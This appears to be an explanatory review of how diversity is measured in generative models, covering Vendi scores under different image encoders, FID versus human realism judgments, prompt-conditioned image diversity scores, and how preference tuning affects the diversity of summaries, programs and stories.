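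A numerical check supports part of the interpretation. The researchers computed a Vendi score for each ImageNet class under every encoder and compared which classes each one scored as varied. The scores from MAE and data2vec agreed closely with each other and with those from raw pixels. The scores from ConvNeXt, CLIP, SwAV and DINOv2 agreed with Inception's and had little in common with those from raw pixels, which suggests that these four encoders' vectors mostly describe objects.

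### The scores for all images together

The next table gives overall and per-class Vendi scores. A Vendi score is the effective number of distinct images in a set. The overall scores use 50,000 images from all classes. The per-class scores use 100 images from each class and are averaged over the 1,000 classes. The last row uses the pixels of images shrunk to 32 × 32 instead of an encoder.

| Encoder | Overall, real photographs | Overall, w = 1.5 | Overall, w = 4 | Per class, real photographs | Per class, w = 1.5 | Per class, w = 4 |
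|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 88.57 | 89.03 | 129.92 | 6.04 | 5.50 | 3.25 |
| SwAV | 55.61 | 43.51 | 59.77 | 8.72 | 6.42 | 4.40 |
| CLIP | 36.56 | 27.61 | 31.90 | 13.74 | 10.17 | 5.72 |
| MAE | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| data2vec | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| DINOv2 | 762.52 | 688.53 | 671.54 | 15.93 | 14.17 | 5.61 |
| SimCLRv2 | 6.74 | 6.77 | 6.38 | 5.17 | 4.99 | 4.15 |
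| ConvNeXt | 951.83 | 824.33 | 687.58 | 28.08 | 23.52 | 8.73 |
| Pixels | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

In Stein and colleagues' figures, strong guidance raised the overall score under four of the eight encoders (Inception, SwAV, CLIP and, barely, MAE), lowered it under three (DINOv2, SimCLRv2 and ConvNeXt) and left it unchanged under data2vec. The score also rose slightly for pixels. In their main text, however, they write that strong guidance raised the score under almost all encoders.

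The changes differ in size as well as direction. Strong guidance raised the score by 46% under Inception but lowered it by only 2.5% under DINOv2. Although variety within a typical class had collapsed, a researcher who saw only the Inception figures might conclude that guidance greatly increases diversity, and one who saw only the DINOv2 figures might conclude that it has little effect.

Including real photographs in the comparison would have raised some suspicion about the Inception scores. Under Inception, the strongly guided images scored far higher than the model's training photographs, which is odd because strong guidance makes images more typical. In Friedman and Dieng's tests with Inception, no image model scored higher than its training data. Those models generated images without class labels, so guidance could not make the classes more distinct.

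### Why the ranking reverses

The per-class scores fell under all six encoders that clearly separated the two settings. Under DINOv2, the average class fell from 14.17 effective images to 5.61. The overall score could still rise because guidance also makes different classes less alike. Images of volcanoes become more like other volcanoes but less like images of sharks.

A property of the Vendi score shows how these effects combine. Friedman and Dieng proved that if a set consists of equally large groups, and items from different groups have a similarity of 0, the overall score is the number of groups times the geometric mean of their scores. Ten such classes of images, each with a score of 5, would have an overall score of 50. If guidance reduced each class's score to 3, the overall score would fall to 30. Greater separation between the classes could not offset this drop, because they were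 already as far apart as possible.

Real classes overlap, so the multiplier is smaller than the number of classes, and it grows as the classes separate. Dividing the overall score by the per-class score gives an estimate of this multiplier, which can be thought of as the effective number of separate classes. The estimate is rough because the published per-class figures are ordinary averages over small samples. With strong guidance, it rose from about 16 to 40 under Inception and from about 49 to 120 under DINOv2. The table splits the effect of strong guidance into the change in the per-class score and the change in the multiplier, whose product is the change in the overall score.

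| Encoder | Diversity within classes | Separation between classes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | × 0.59 | × 2.47 | × 1.46 |
| SwAV | × 0.69 | × 2.00 | × 1.37 |
| CLIP | × 0.56 | × 2.05 | × 1.16 |
| DINOv2 | × 0.40 | × 2.46 | × 0.98 |
| SimCLRv2 | × 0.83 | × 1.13 | × 0.94 |
| ConvNeXt | × 0.37 | × 2.25 | × 0.83 |

The classes became about two to two and a half times as separate under every encoder except SimCLRv2. The encoders' results differ mainly in how much variety was lost within each class. The loss was largest under DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, which also gave real photographs the highest per-class scores. It was smaller under Inception, where the increased separation between classes more than offset it.

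The per-class score is therefore the better measure here. The user chooses the class, so differences between classes mostly reflect that choice rather than the model. The same is true of differences between replies pooled over different prompts. The overall score would be more relevant for a model that chose its own subjects.

### Fifty thousand images that count as one

Under MAE and data2vec, 50,000 photographs from 1,000 categories have a Vendi score barely above 1, meaning they count as little more than one image. Some text encoders have a similarly high baseline similarity. A Vendi score as low as 1.15 requires an average squared cosine between images of at least 1/1.15, or 0.87, so a typical cosine is about 0.93 or higher. Changes in the second decimal place may still be informative.

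An encoder that is useless for counting different images of sharks can still match human judgments of blur very well. Stein and colleagues also tested the encoders on a dataset in which people saw two distorted versions of an image patch and chose the one closer to the original. MAE and data2vec matched people's choices best, and SimCLRv2 did worst. The distortions included blur, noise and compression, which affect the low-level detail that MAE needs to fill in hidden patches.

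### How many images the score needs

The Vendi score also depends on sample size. A small sample tends to score too low because it misses some of the variety.

In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) studied how quickly this error disappears. With cosine similarity, the number of non-zero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of coordinates in the embedding, however many images are used. This limits how high the score can go, but it also means a moderate sample is enough. With a 768-coordinate version of DINOv2, the score for ImageNet photographs had almost stopped rising by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity function, which has no such limit, the score was still rising considerably at 20,000 images, about the largest sample researchers normally use because the computation becomes so slow.

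They solve this by keeping only the largest t eigenvalues and dividing the sum of the others equally among them. This truncated score converges with a sample size proportional to t. They also proved that the q = 2 version of the score, which gives more weight to common items, converges under any similarity function.

The overall scores for DiT-XL-2 use cosine similarity and 50,000 images, so sample size doesn't explain the disagreement between encoders. The per-class scores are less reliable because they use only 100 images, far fewer than the number of coordinates in an embedding. A per-class score such as 14.17 is probably too low, and it isn't comparable with a score from a different number of images. Comparing the two settings is safer because both use the same number of images.

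### The dispute over Inception

Inception became standard through the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for years the main score for ranking image generators. To compute it, a researcher passes real and generated images through Inception, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of vectors, and measures the distance between the two distributions. With means μ and covariance matrices Σ for the real (r) and generated (g) images, the formula is:

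FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

In one dimension, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Generated images with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 have an FID of 4. So do generated images with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. FID therefore can't show whether a model's images are unrealistic or too much alike.

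Stein and colleagues tested FID against human judgments of realism. They used 41 models that other researchers had trained on small general images, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, and generated 100,000 images from most of them. For each model, at least 25 people practised on 40 images and then judged whether each of 200 more was real or fake. Half of the 200 were real. In total, 1,036 people gave about 207,000 answers. An error rate of 50% would mean that people could not tell a model's images from photographs.

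The table shows four of the ImageNet models. StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. LDM is another diffusion model. The last column uses the same formula with DINOv2 in place of Inception. Lower distances are better.

| Model | Human error rate | FID | Distance under DINOv2 |
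|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2, w = 1.5 | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| LDM | 30.9% | 4.29 | 112 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 15.3% | 2.91 | 215 |
| GigaGAN | 21.2% | 4.16 | 228 |

StyleGAN-XL scored almost as well on FID as DiT-XL-2 and clearly better than LDM, although people spotted its fakes much more easily. More generally, diffusion models fooled people more often than GANs did on every dataset except faces, where the two were level, but the GANs often scored better on FID. Outside the dataset of small images, no common score computed with Inception correlated strongly with human judgments, but the Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 did.

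FID also reflects diversity, so Stein and colleagues compared per-class Vendi scores to check whether diffusion models scored worse because their images were less varied. In important cases, they found the opposite. GigaGAN's diversity was much further from that of real photographs than most diffusion models' was, yet its FID was better. This check isn't fully independent, because the diversity scores came from DINOv2, the encoder they favored.

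The two settings of DiT-XL-2 complicate the case against Inception. Of the eleven ImageNet models, DiT-XL-2 with strong guidance produced the most convincing images, with a human error rate of 33.0%, but had the worst FID, at 17.24. FID and the Vendi score used the same Inception vectors, which changed a lot under strong guidance. The change worsened FID, which compares the images with real photographs, but raised the overall Vendi score, which measures diversity without a reference set. Some of the problem therefore comes from the statistic and would remain with a different encoder.

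### Realism does not validate a diversity score

Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 because its distances matched people's judgments, its heatmaps covered both objects and overall structure, and its overall Vendi score ranked the two settings of DiT-XL-2 in the expected order. The human experiment is the strongest evidence of the three, but it measured realism rather than diversity. Participants judged one image at a time, so they could not have noticed if a model kept producing the same image.

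MAE's distances also matched human judgments of realism much better than Inception's did, but its Vendi scores for 50,000 photographs are barely higher than for a single one. DiT-XL-2's strongly guided images fooled people most often and varied least within each class. They still had the second-best DINOv2 distance of the eleven models, so this distance seems to weight realism more than diversity, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge.

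Two other popular measures of diversity, recall and coverage, also gave conflicting results on guidance. Both measure the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, but recall defines "nearby" by the spacing of the generated images and coverage by the spacing of the real ones. Under DINOv2, strong guidance lowered recall from 0.84 to 0.60 but slightly raised coverage, from 0.94 to 0.95. Across the models, both measures tended to rise with realism, which a pure measure of diversity should not do.

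Pasarkar and Dieng later rescored 40 of the models in the DINOv2 space. One version of the Vendi score, 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, was higher for models whose images fooled people more often and for models whose images lay unusually close to their training data. They concluded that the most realistic models produce many near-copies of training images. The link with training data may be real, but a high score doesn't imply many near-copies, because a big cluster of them raises the largest eigenvalue and lowers the score. When Stein and colleagues searched directly for copied pixels, they found many copies on the dataset of small images but no conclusive cases on the other three datasets.

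### Tests since 2023

Image evaluations now commonly use DINOv2, usually alongside Inception. For example, *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports both distances and cites the human experiment as the reason for including DINOv2.

Later work has found limits to using DINOv2 as the replacement. *GPIC* (2026) compared eight versions of DINOv2, which differed in size and in whether they had registers, extra inputs that reduce artefacts. The distances changed with the version, but the ranking of five image models stayed fairly stable, with an agreement of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID's behaviour depends on which real images serve as the reference, even after switching to DINOv2.

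Another response is to use several encoders. By FID alone, the best generators now appear to surpass real photographs kept out of the reference set, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) therefore averages distances over six encoders, including Inception, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. It first divides each distance by the distance for held-out photographs, because raw distances can differ between encoders by orders of magnitude. This makes it harder for a generator to score well by exploiting flaws that one encoder misses, but the average still mixes realism with diversity.

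Researchers also use DINOv2 to measure diversity directly. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses it to compute a Vendi score for eight images per prompt, and adds DreamSim to capture other kinds of visual similarity. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes DreamSim, which reflects layout, pose and subject, from the older measure LPIPS, which mainly reflects colour and texture.

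These uses need evidence about diversity itself, which the 2023 experiment did not provide. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) compared Vendi scores under different encoders with people's judgments of how varied sets of images were. Encoders that used only the images matched those judgments best, and they included both DINOv2 and Inception. The case against using Inception to measure realism therefore does not carry over directly to diversity.

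## Diversity of text-to-image models for a given prompt

Images generated from one prompt can differ in many ways, and a single diversity score doesn't show which. Suppose a user asks two models for eight images of "a doctor". The first produces eight young men in eight different rooms. The second produces men and women of several ages, all in the same corridor. Which set is more diverse depends on whether the user needs varied backgrounds or varied people.

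An embedding-based diversity score depends partly on the choice of encoder. The table shows how scores based on CLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on different views of the same image, would probably respond to different changes. The two entries marked "tested" come from direct experiments, and the others are inferred from the training tasks and from the heatmaps by Stein and colleagues.

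| Change among the doctors | CLIP-based score | DINOv2-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | Rises (tested) | Probably rises, by an unknown amount |
| Type of doctor, such as surgeon or dentist | Probably rises, as captions name the type | Probably rises if clothes and equipment differ |
| Background | Probably rises if a caption would mention it | Probably rises |
| Colour of the scrubs | May rise a little | May rise a little, as training includes recoloured views |
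| Viewpoint and pose | Probably rises a little | Probably rises more |
| Words on a badge or sign | Can rise a lot (tested) | Probably rises a little |

In *Scendi Score*, Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2025) generated images of doctors with the model FLUX.1-dev and scored their diversity with a CLIP-based measure. The score was lowest when all the doctors were senior men and rose as they added other ages and genders. In a second test, they wrote random class names on photographs of ten kinds of object, and the main clusters of CLIP embeddings then followed the words instead of the objects. Images of near-identical doctors might therefore get a high CLIP-based diversity score if their badges had different words on them.

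### People need to know which attribute to judge

Human raters face the same ambiguity. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* tested them on pairs of image sets where the more diverse set was already known. For example, one pair contained a set of roses in eight colours and a set of eight kinds of red flower. If the question is about colour, the roses are more diverse.

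When the question didn't name an attribute, raters gave the intended answer for 30.0% of pairs with four images per set and 26.7% with eight. Choosing at random between "left", "right" and "equal" would give 33%. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. Accuracy on sets of eight reached 77.9% when raters also first counted the different values in each set, such as colours or materials. Choosing the set with eight kinds of flower is a reasonable answer to a vague question, so the low initial figures don't show that people are bad at seeing variety.

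The researchers then used the counting method to compare five image models on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and colour. They grouped each model's images into sets of eight, and five people judged each comparison. Raters agreed closely, and no model was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. The prompts excluded people, so the results don't cover diversity of age or gender.

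Vendi scores agreed with the human judgments about 65% of the time, whichever encoder produced the embeddings. The researchers left out ties, so random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement rose to about 80% on the quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts differed by more than four. Some of the remaining disagreement may not be error, since raters judged one attribute while the Vendi score reflected every feature the encoder captured.

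Inception did poorly on the constructed sets but was among the best encoders on the comparisons with large gaps. The researchers suggest that image models usually lack diversity because they produce nearly the same picture repeatedly, which Inception detects well. It is less useful when only the background or only the animal changes.

Some of the encoders tested take a question along with the image. Asking "What is the color of the apple?" should have focused the embedding on colour, but it gave no consistent improvement over asking "Where is the Eiffel Tower?". The question seems to have had little effect on the embeddings.

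The encoder also affected which models differed significantly. Human ratings did not differ significantly between Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, but Imagen 3 scored significantly higher under Inception. Under a classifier called ViT, at least one other model scored significantly higher than Imagen 3. ViT had been the most accurate encoder on the constructed sets, but its ranking of the models didn't match people's.

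### Counting the values of an attribute

If the attribute has a name, a program can label each image and count the labels. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, did this for 12 image models and 100 concepts, with 600 images per concept from each model. The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes six prompts that mention a concept, such as a cookie, without specifying its attributes. Three describe common situations and three describe unusual ones, such as a cookie in a volcano crater.
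2. The language model lists questions about the concept, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", with possible answers.
3. GPT-4o answers the questions for each image. Images that fit none of the listed answers are left out.
4. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so 0 means that every image has the same value and 1 means that all values are equally common.

Suppose a question about cookie shape has six possible answers, and 98% of the cookies are round and 2% are square. The entropy is 0.14 bits and the maximum is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, so the score is 0.05. The effective number of shapes is 1.1.

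Rassin and colleagues found one model whose cookies were 98% round. When they pooled the six prompts, no model's diversity score averaged more than 0.64. FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.47, the score for a yes-or-no attribute with a 90/10 split. For single prompts, the averages ranged from 0.32 for FLUX.1-dev to 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.1. Larger models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.7, but they also differed from the smaller ones in training and design.

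GPT-4o's answers matched the majority of three human annotators for 90.2% of 1,000 images. This supports the individual labels, but no one rated the diversity of whole sets. Labelling errors can also make a set look more varied than it is. If every cookie were round but GPT-4o called 10% of them square, the score would be 0.18 instead of 0. The score also depends on the list of values. The list for bears includes sloth bears and sun bears, so a model gets a perfect score only if it draws each of them as often as grizzlies.

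Rassin and colleagues argue that embedding-based metrics miss this kind of variety because two bottles that differ only in colour have very similar embeddings. They measured the distance between the distributions of attributes in generated and real images, and found that it correlated weakly with two CLIP-based metrics (0 to 0.12 with FID and −0.15 to −0.20 with recall). These weak correlations are the evidence for their claim. The researchers interpret the negative correlations with recall as a sharp contrast, but measures that agreed would correlate negatively, because a low distance and a high recall are both good.

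### Conditional-Vendi: dividing out the prompts

Benchmarks often use thousands of different prompts with one image each. A model may then produce varied images only because the prompts are varied. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, try to remove this contribution. They compute the similarity of every pair of images and of every pair of prompts, then multiply the two. The product is high only if both the images and their prompts are alike. The score is

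Conditional-Vendi = Vendi score of the products / Vendi score of the prompts

For example, suppose there are two identical pictures of a dog and two identical pictures of a cat, and the dog pictures have a similarity of 0 to the cat pictures. The table shows the scores for these four pictures with different prompts.

| Prompts | Vendi, images | Vendi, prompts | Vendi, products | Conditional-Vendi |
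|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog" twice, "a cat" twice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "An animal" four times | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The prompts account for all the variety in the first row, while the model determined which animals appeared in the second. Jalali and colleagues found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion XL images of up to ten kinds of animal. Adding more kinds always raised the ordinary Vendi score, but it raised Conditional-Vendi much less when the prompts named the animals.

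The method depends on some prompts being similar. If all four prompts were unrelated, the score would be 4/4 = 1 whatever the pictures showed. If the similarity function treated all prompts as the same, the result would be the ordinary Vendi score. Jalali and colleagues chose the narrowest setting that gave stable scores, but that setting may not match people's sense of which prompts are alike.

The researchers used DINOv2 to embed the images and CLIP or Gemini to embed the prompts. With the image model PixArt-α, prompts about dogs scored 82.81 and prompts about airplanes scored 21.29. Two other models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the models' diversity is uneven across subjects. But DINOv2 may also separate dogs more finely than airplanes, and scoring real photographs of both would help show how much of the gap comes from the encoder. The researchers acknowledge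 that the choice of embedding can bias the score, but didn't report results with another image encoder.

Conditional-Vendi can also give a model a higher score for missing part of a prompt, because its images then vary in ways the prompt doesn't explain. In a comparison of four models on everyday captions, GigaGAN's images were more diverse than FLUX's but missed some features of the prompts.

### Scendi: subtracting what the prompt predicts

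Scendi uses CLIP, which puts images and texts in the same space. Ospanov and colleagues first find the matrix Γ that best predicts the image embeddings from the prompt embeddings. They then subtract each prediction:

remainder = CLIP(image) − Γ × CLIP(prompt)

The score measures how varied the remainders are. It equals V^τ, where V is the effective number of directions in the remainders and τ is the share of the images' total squared length that the prompts don't predict. If V is 10 and τ is 0.3, the score is 10^0.3 = 2.0. If the prompts predicted less and τ were 0.5, the score would be 3.2.

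Ospanov and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. They paired each picture with two prompts, one that named the shape ("1 red cylinder") and one that did not ("1 red object").

| Score | One shape | Two shapes | Three shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi | 5.93 | 7.03 | 9.46 |
| Scendi, shape named | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| Scendi, shape not named | 2.53 | 2.96 | 3.70 |

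As intended, adding shapes raised Scendi only if the prompts didn't mention them. The first column, where all the objects have the same shape, is harder to explain. Naming that shape can't help to predict how the pictures differ, yet it raised the score from 2.53 to 2.94. Pictures of young male doctors also scored higher when the prompts specified age and gender. The researchers see the lower score for vague prompts as a sign of bias, since the model could have shown other people. This interpretation is reasonable for doctors, but it means Scendi scores are comparable only between models given the same prompts.

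The Scendi score still rose as more cat breeds were added when OpenCLIP, FairCLIP or BLIP2 replaced CLIP. These encoders all connect images with text, and the test didn't measure whether they would rank different image models in the same order. In a comparison of DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, Kandinsky 3 and FLUX.1-schnell on 5,000 captions, Scendi correlated with the ordinary Vendi score. Since all four models had the same prompts, removing the prompts' contribution may have had little effect on their ranking.

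### When the same encoder steers and grades

Researchers also use diversity scores to judge methods that make image models' outputs more varied. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* introduces feature self-guidance, which generates eight images together and pushes their internal features apart early in the process, without using an outside encoder.

The paper reports four diversity scores. Two of them, the Vendi score and the average distance between images, use DINOv2. The third is the average distance under DreamSim. The fourth is the average similarity under SSCD, a network for detecting copied images, so a lower score means more diversity. The last column of the table shows how well the images match the prompt, as measured by CLIP.

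| Model and method | DINOv2 distance | Vendi, DINOv2 | DreamSim distance | SSCD similarity | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, ordinary sampling | 0.57 | 2.77 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 32.43 |
| Feature self-guidance | 0.68 | 3.57 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 32.05 |
| Group Inference | 0.70 | 3.61 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 32.37 |
| CADS | 0.85 | 7.31 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 18.05 |
| FLUX.2-Klein, ordinary sampling | 0.46 | 2.14 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 33.78 |
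| Feature self-guidance | 0.60 | 2.73 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 33.27 |
| Group Inference | 0.51 | 2.52 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 33.51 |
| CADS | 0.50 | 2.42 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 19.01 |

Feature self-guidance increased diversity on both models according to all four scores. The scores are not all independent, because two share an encoder and this version of DreamSim is built on DINO, DINOv2's predecessor. The researchers also seem to have tuned some of the method's settings on the same prompts and scores, which may have slightly inflated its results.

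Group Inference, a rival method, generates 128 candidates and selects eight. It uses DINOv2 to choose varied images and CLIP to choose ones that fit the prompt, so the same encoders select its images and grade them. On FLUX.1-dev, it beat feature self-guidance on both DINOv2 scores but not on DreamSim or SSCD. On FLUX.2-Klein, it improved both DINOv2 scores over ordinary sampling, but SSCD similarity got worse. With only 64 candidates, the DreamSim score also got slightly worse. These results are consistent with selection partly exploiting features specific to DINOv2, although the encoders may also be sensitive to different kinds of variety.

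CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding, shows why diversity scores need a check that the images match the prompt. On FLUX.1-dev, it had by far the best diversity on all four scores, including a Vendi score of 7.31 out of 8, but its images largely ignored the prompt. On FLUX.2-Klein, CADS was more diverse than ordinary sampling when measured with the DINOv2 encoder, but much less diverse with DreamSim or SSCD.

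Jalali and colleagues used the Vendi score to guide PixArt-Σ with one encoder, then measured the diversity of the results with another, DINOv2. Guidance based on CLIP embeddings reached a Vendi score of 261.73, while guidance based on the model's own compressed image representation reached 298.15. Using Conditional-Vendi with that representation gave 312.80. The CLIP version also applied guidance more often and at a different strength, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap.

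Human raters can check diversity without an encoder. In a small study in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, 15 volunteers judged 20 comparisons and clearly preferred feature self-guidance for diversity, including over Group Inference. They rated image diversity in general rather than a named attribute, so their preference doesn't show which kind of variety increased.

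## Preference tuning under several measures of diversity

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chatbot in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and preference tuning then trains it on judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judged pairs without a separate reward model.

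Studies since 2023 have found that preference tuning can reduce the diversity of outputs, increase it or leave it unchanged, although many researchers believe that tuning reduces it. The result depends on the measure and on whether bad outputs are counted, so it sometimes differs for the same set of outputs.

### The evidence that RLHF reduces diversity

A common source for this belief is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured their diversity in three ways. The first was expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), a version of distinct-n that corrects its bias towards short texts. The second was the average cosine distance between Sentence-BERT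 embeddings. The third used a natural language inference (NLI) model to predict whether summaries contradict each other, which raises the score, or imply each other, which lowers it.

The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less diverse than the SFT model's according to the n-gram and embedding scores, but the NLI score showed no meaningful difference. The abstract reports a loss "across a variety of measures", but the loss appeared in only two of the three.

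Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one summary of each. RLHF still reduced diversity, but much less than it did among summaries of the same post. They then had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries on the n-gram and embedding scores, so selecting for high reward doesn't explain the drop on its own. Surprisingly, a stronger penalty for departing from the SFT model reduced diversity for a given post even further.

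The evidence comes mainly from summarisation. In initial tests on general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the metrics suited short texts better and that the RLHF model's longer answers distorted the scores. Because a summary has to repeat what the post says, a model can lose variety on this task without losing any ideas a reader would want.

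None of the three scores measures quality. If an SFT model sometimes summarizes a post incorrectly, the bad summary differs from the good ones and raises the diversity score. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries, so some of the diversity lost after RLHF may have come from mistakes.

### Programs that do different things

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested this possibility with computer programs. They took 108 programming competition problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input, an example and an empty function. One task says that each dataset consists of four real numbers. The model has to decide what to do with them, such as treating them as coordinates and calculating a distance, or adding them up.

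Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The researchers ran every program on a fixed set of test inputs, with at least ten inputs per task. A program was valid if it returned a value for every input without an error. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs for all the inputs. The main score was

effective semantic diversity = number of different behaviours among valid programs / 32

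If 20 of the 32 programs run and they show 8 different behaviours, the score is 8/32 = 0.25.

This method needs no encoder or judge, and renaming a variable or rewriting a loop can't change the score. But it counts two programs that sort a list by different methods as the same, because they return the same list. It also compares data types, so a program that returns 5 and one that returns 5.0 count as different. The standard for validity is low, since a function that only returns its input would pass.

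The researchers compared this score with three others. The lexical score was EAD for sequences of four tokens. The syntactic score counted distinct pieces of the programs' syntax trees after the researchers replaced variable names with standard ones. The embedding score was the average cosine distance under CodeBERTScore, which uses an encoder for code.

### Opposite results for the same programs

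Shypula and colleagues report differences between training methods as Cohen's d, which is usually the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

Suppose SFT models score 20 on average, models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) score 25 on average, and the standard deviation in each group is 2. Then d is 2.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average RL score is higher than 99% of the SFT scores. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large, and it would put the average RL score above 79% of the SFT scores.

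Each score here is a model's average over all 108 tasks with one style of prompt. These averages may vary little, in which case even a modest change produces a large d. The d value therefore doesn't show how many more distinct programs a user would get.

The table shows d for several comparisons. A positive number means that the second type of model scored higher.

| Comparison | Valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Syntactic | Lexical | Embedding |
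|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 1.37 | 1.36 | −0.34 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.90 | −0.63 | −1.52 |
| SFT to RL | 3.19 | 2.49 | −2.43 | −1.20 | −2.29 |
| DPO to RL | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.78 | −0.01 |

The programs varied more in what they did after RL than after SFT, but all three conventional scores fell. A researcher with only the embedding score would have concluded that RL severely reduced diversity.

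The SFT-to-RL comparison seems to rest on nine pairs, from three RL models with three styles of prompt each. Every measure in this comparison has a p-value of 0.004, the lowest possible with nine pairs (2/2⁹), which requires all nine to change in the same direction. However, the RL models all come from one family, Tulu 3, and went through DPO before RL, so the comparison shows the combined effect of both stages. DPO alone produced no significant gain in effective diversity over SFT.

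### Counting only the programs that run

Effective diversity increased largely because many more of the RL models' programs ran. A broken program adds nothing to effective diversity, but its unusual text can raise the other scores. In the following invented example, a model scores higher while repeating itself more.

| | SFT model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 32 | 32 |
| Valid programs | 12 | 26 |
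| Different behaviours | 10 | 14 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Chance that two valid programs differ | 0.97 | 0.76 |

In this example, two of the SFT model's behaviours occur twice each, while 13 of the RL model's 26 valid programs behave identically. The RL model still produces a larger number of distinct behaviours because it has more than twice as many valid programs.

Shypula and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with valid programs only, measuring diversity as the chance that two of them differ. Dividing the number of distinct behaviours by the number of valid programs would have penalised the RL models for producing more valid programs, since repeats become more likely as a sample grows. The table shows the new values of d.

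| Comparison, valid programs only | Behaviour | Syntactic | Lexical | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | −0.71 | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.89 |
| SFT to RL | −3.12 | −0.28 | 0.08 | −2.25 |
| DPO to RL | −0.43 | −1.16 | −1.24 | −0.05 |

Among valid programs, the RL models repeated the same behaviour much more often than the SFT models. The embedding score also fell, but the syntactic and lexical scores did not change significantly, so these measures of form did not detect the partial collapse in behaviour.

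An earlier workshop abstract by Shypula and colleagues said that preference tuning reduces syntactic diversity "while preserving semantic diversity". Among valid programs only, the results show almost the reverse for RL compared with SFT. The current version of the paper acknowledges that preference-tuned models repeat themselves more among valid programs, and attributes their higher effective diversity to producing more valid programs.

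These results also make the embedding look better than it did at first. Its diversity score fell in both comparisons, while behavioural diversity rose when broken programs counted and fell when they were excluded. This suggests that broken programs caused much of the disagreement between the two measures. However, because the embedding score fell both times, its agreement with behavioural diversity when broken programs were excluded may have had nothing to do with behaviour.

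Changing the encoder did not solve the problem with broken programs. Base Llama 3.1 8B scored as more diverse than the instruction-tuned version under both CodeBERTScore and embeddings from Code Llama, a language model for code, although far fewer of the base model's programs ran. The researchers also had a language model judge diversity, but its scores rose with the sampling temperature and did not seem to reflect quality.

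Which result matters depends on the use. Someone who requests 32 programs will get more different working ones from the RL model, but checking whether training narrowed the model's range requires looking at valid programs alone. Because programs are easy to test, a developer who needs many different ones could also sample more from the SFT model and discard the failures. In the invented example, about 70 programs from the SFT model would yield 26 valid ones, probably with more than 14 behaviours.

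### Stories judged by a language model

Shypula and colleagues also tested models on 100 creative writing prompts. Stories can't be run like programs, so they asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They defined the effective distance between two stories as

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

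Compared with SFT, preference tuning raised effective and lexical diversity but lowered the paper's "neural" score. For programs, that score is based on an embedding. For stories, it is GPT-4.1-mini's judgment of how different the stories are, regardless of quality. The effective and neural scores therefore appear to use the same kind of similarity rating, and they move in opposite directions because of the quality ratings.

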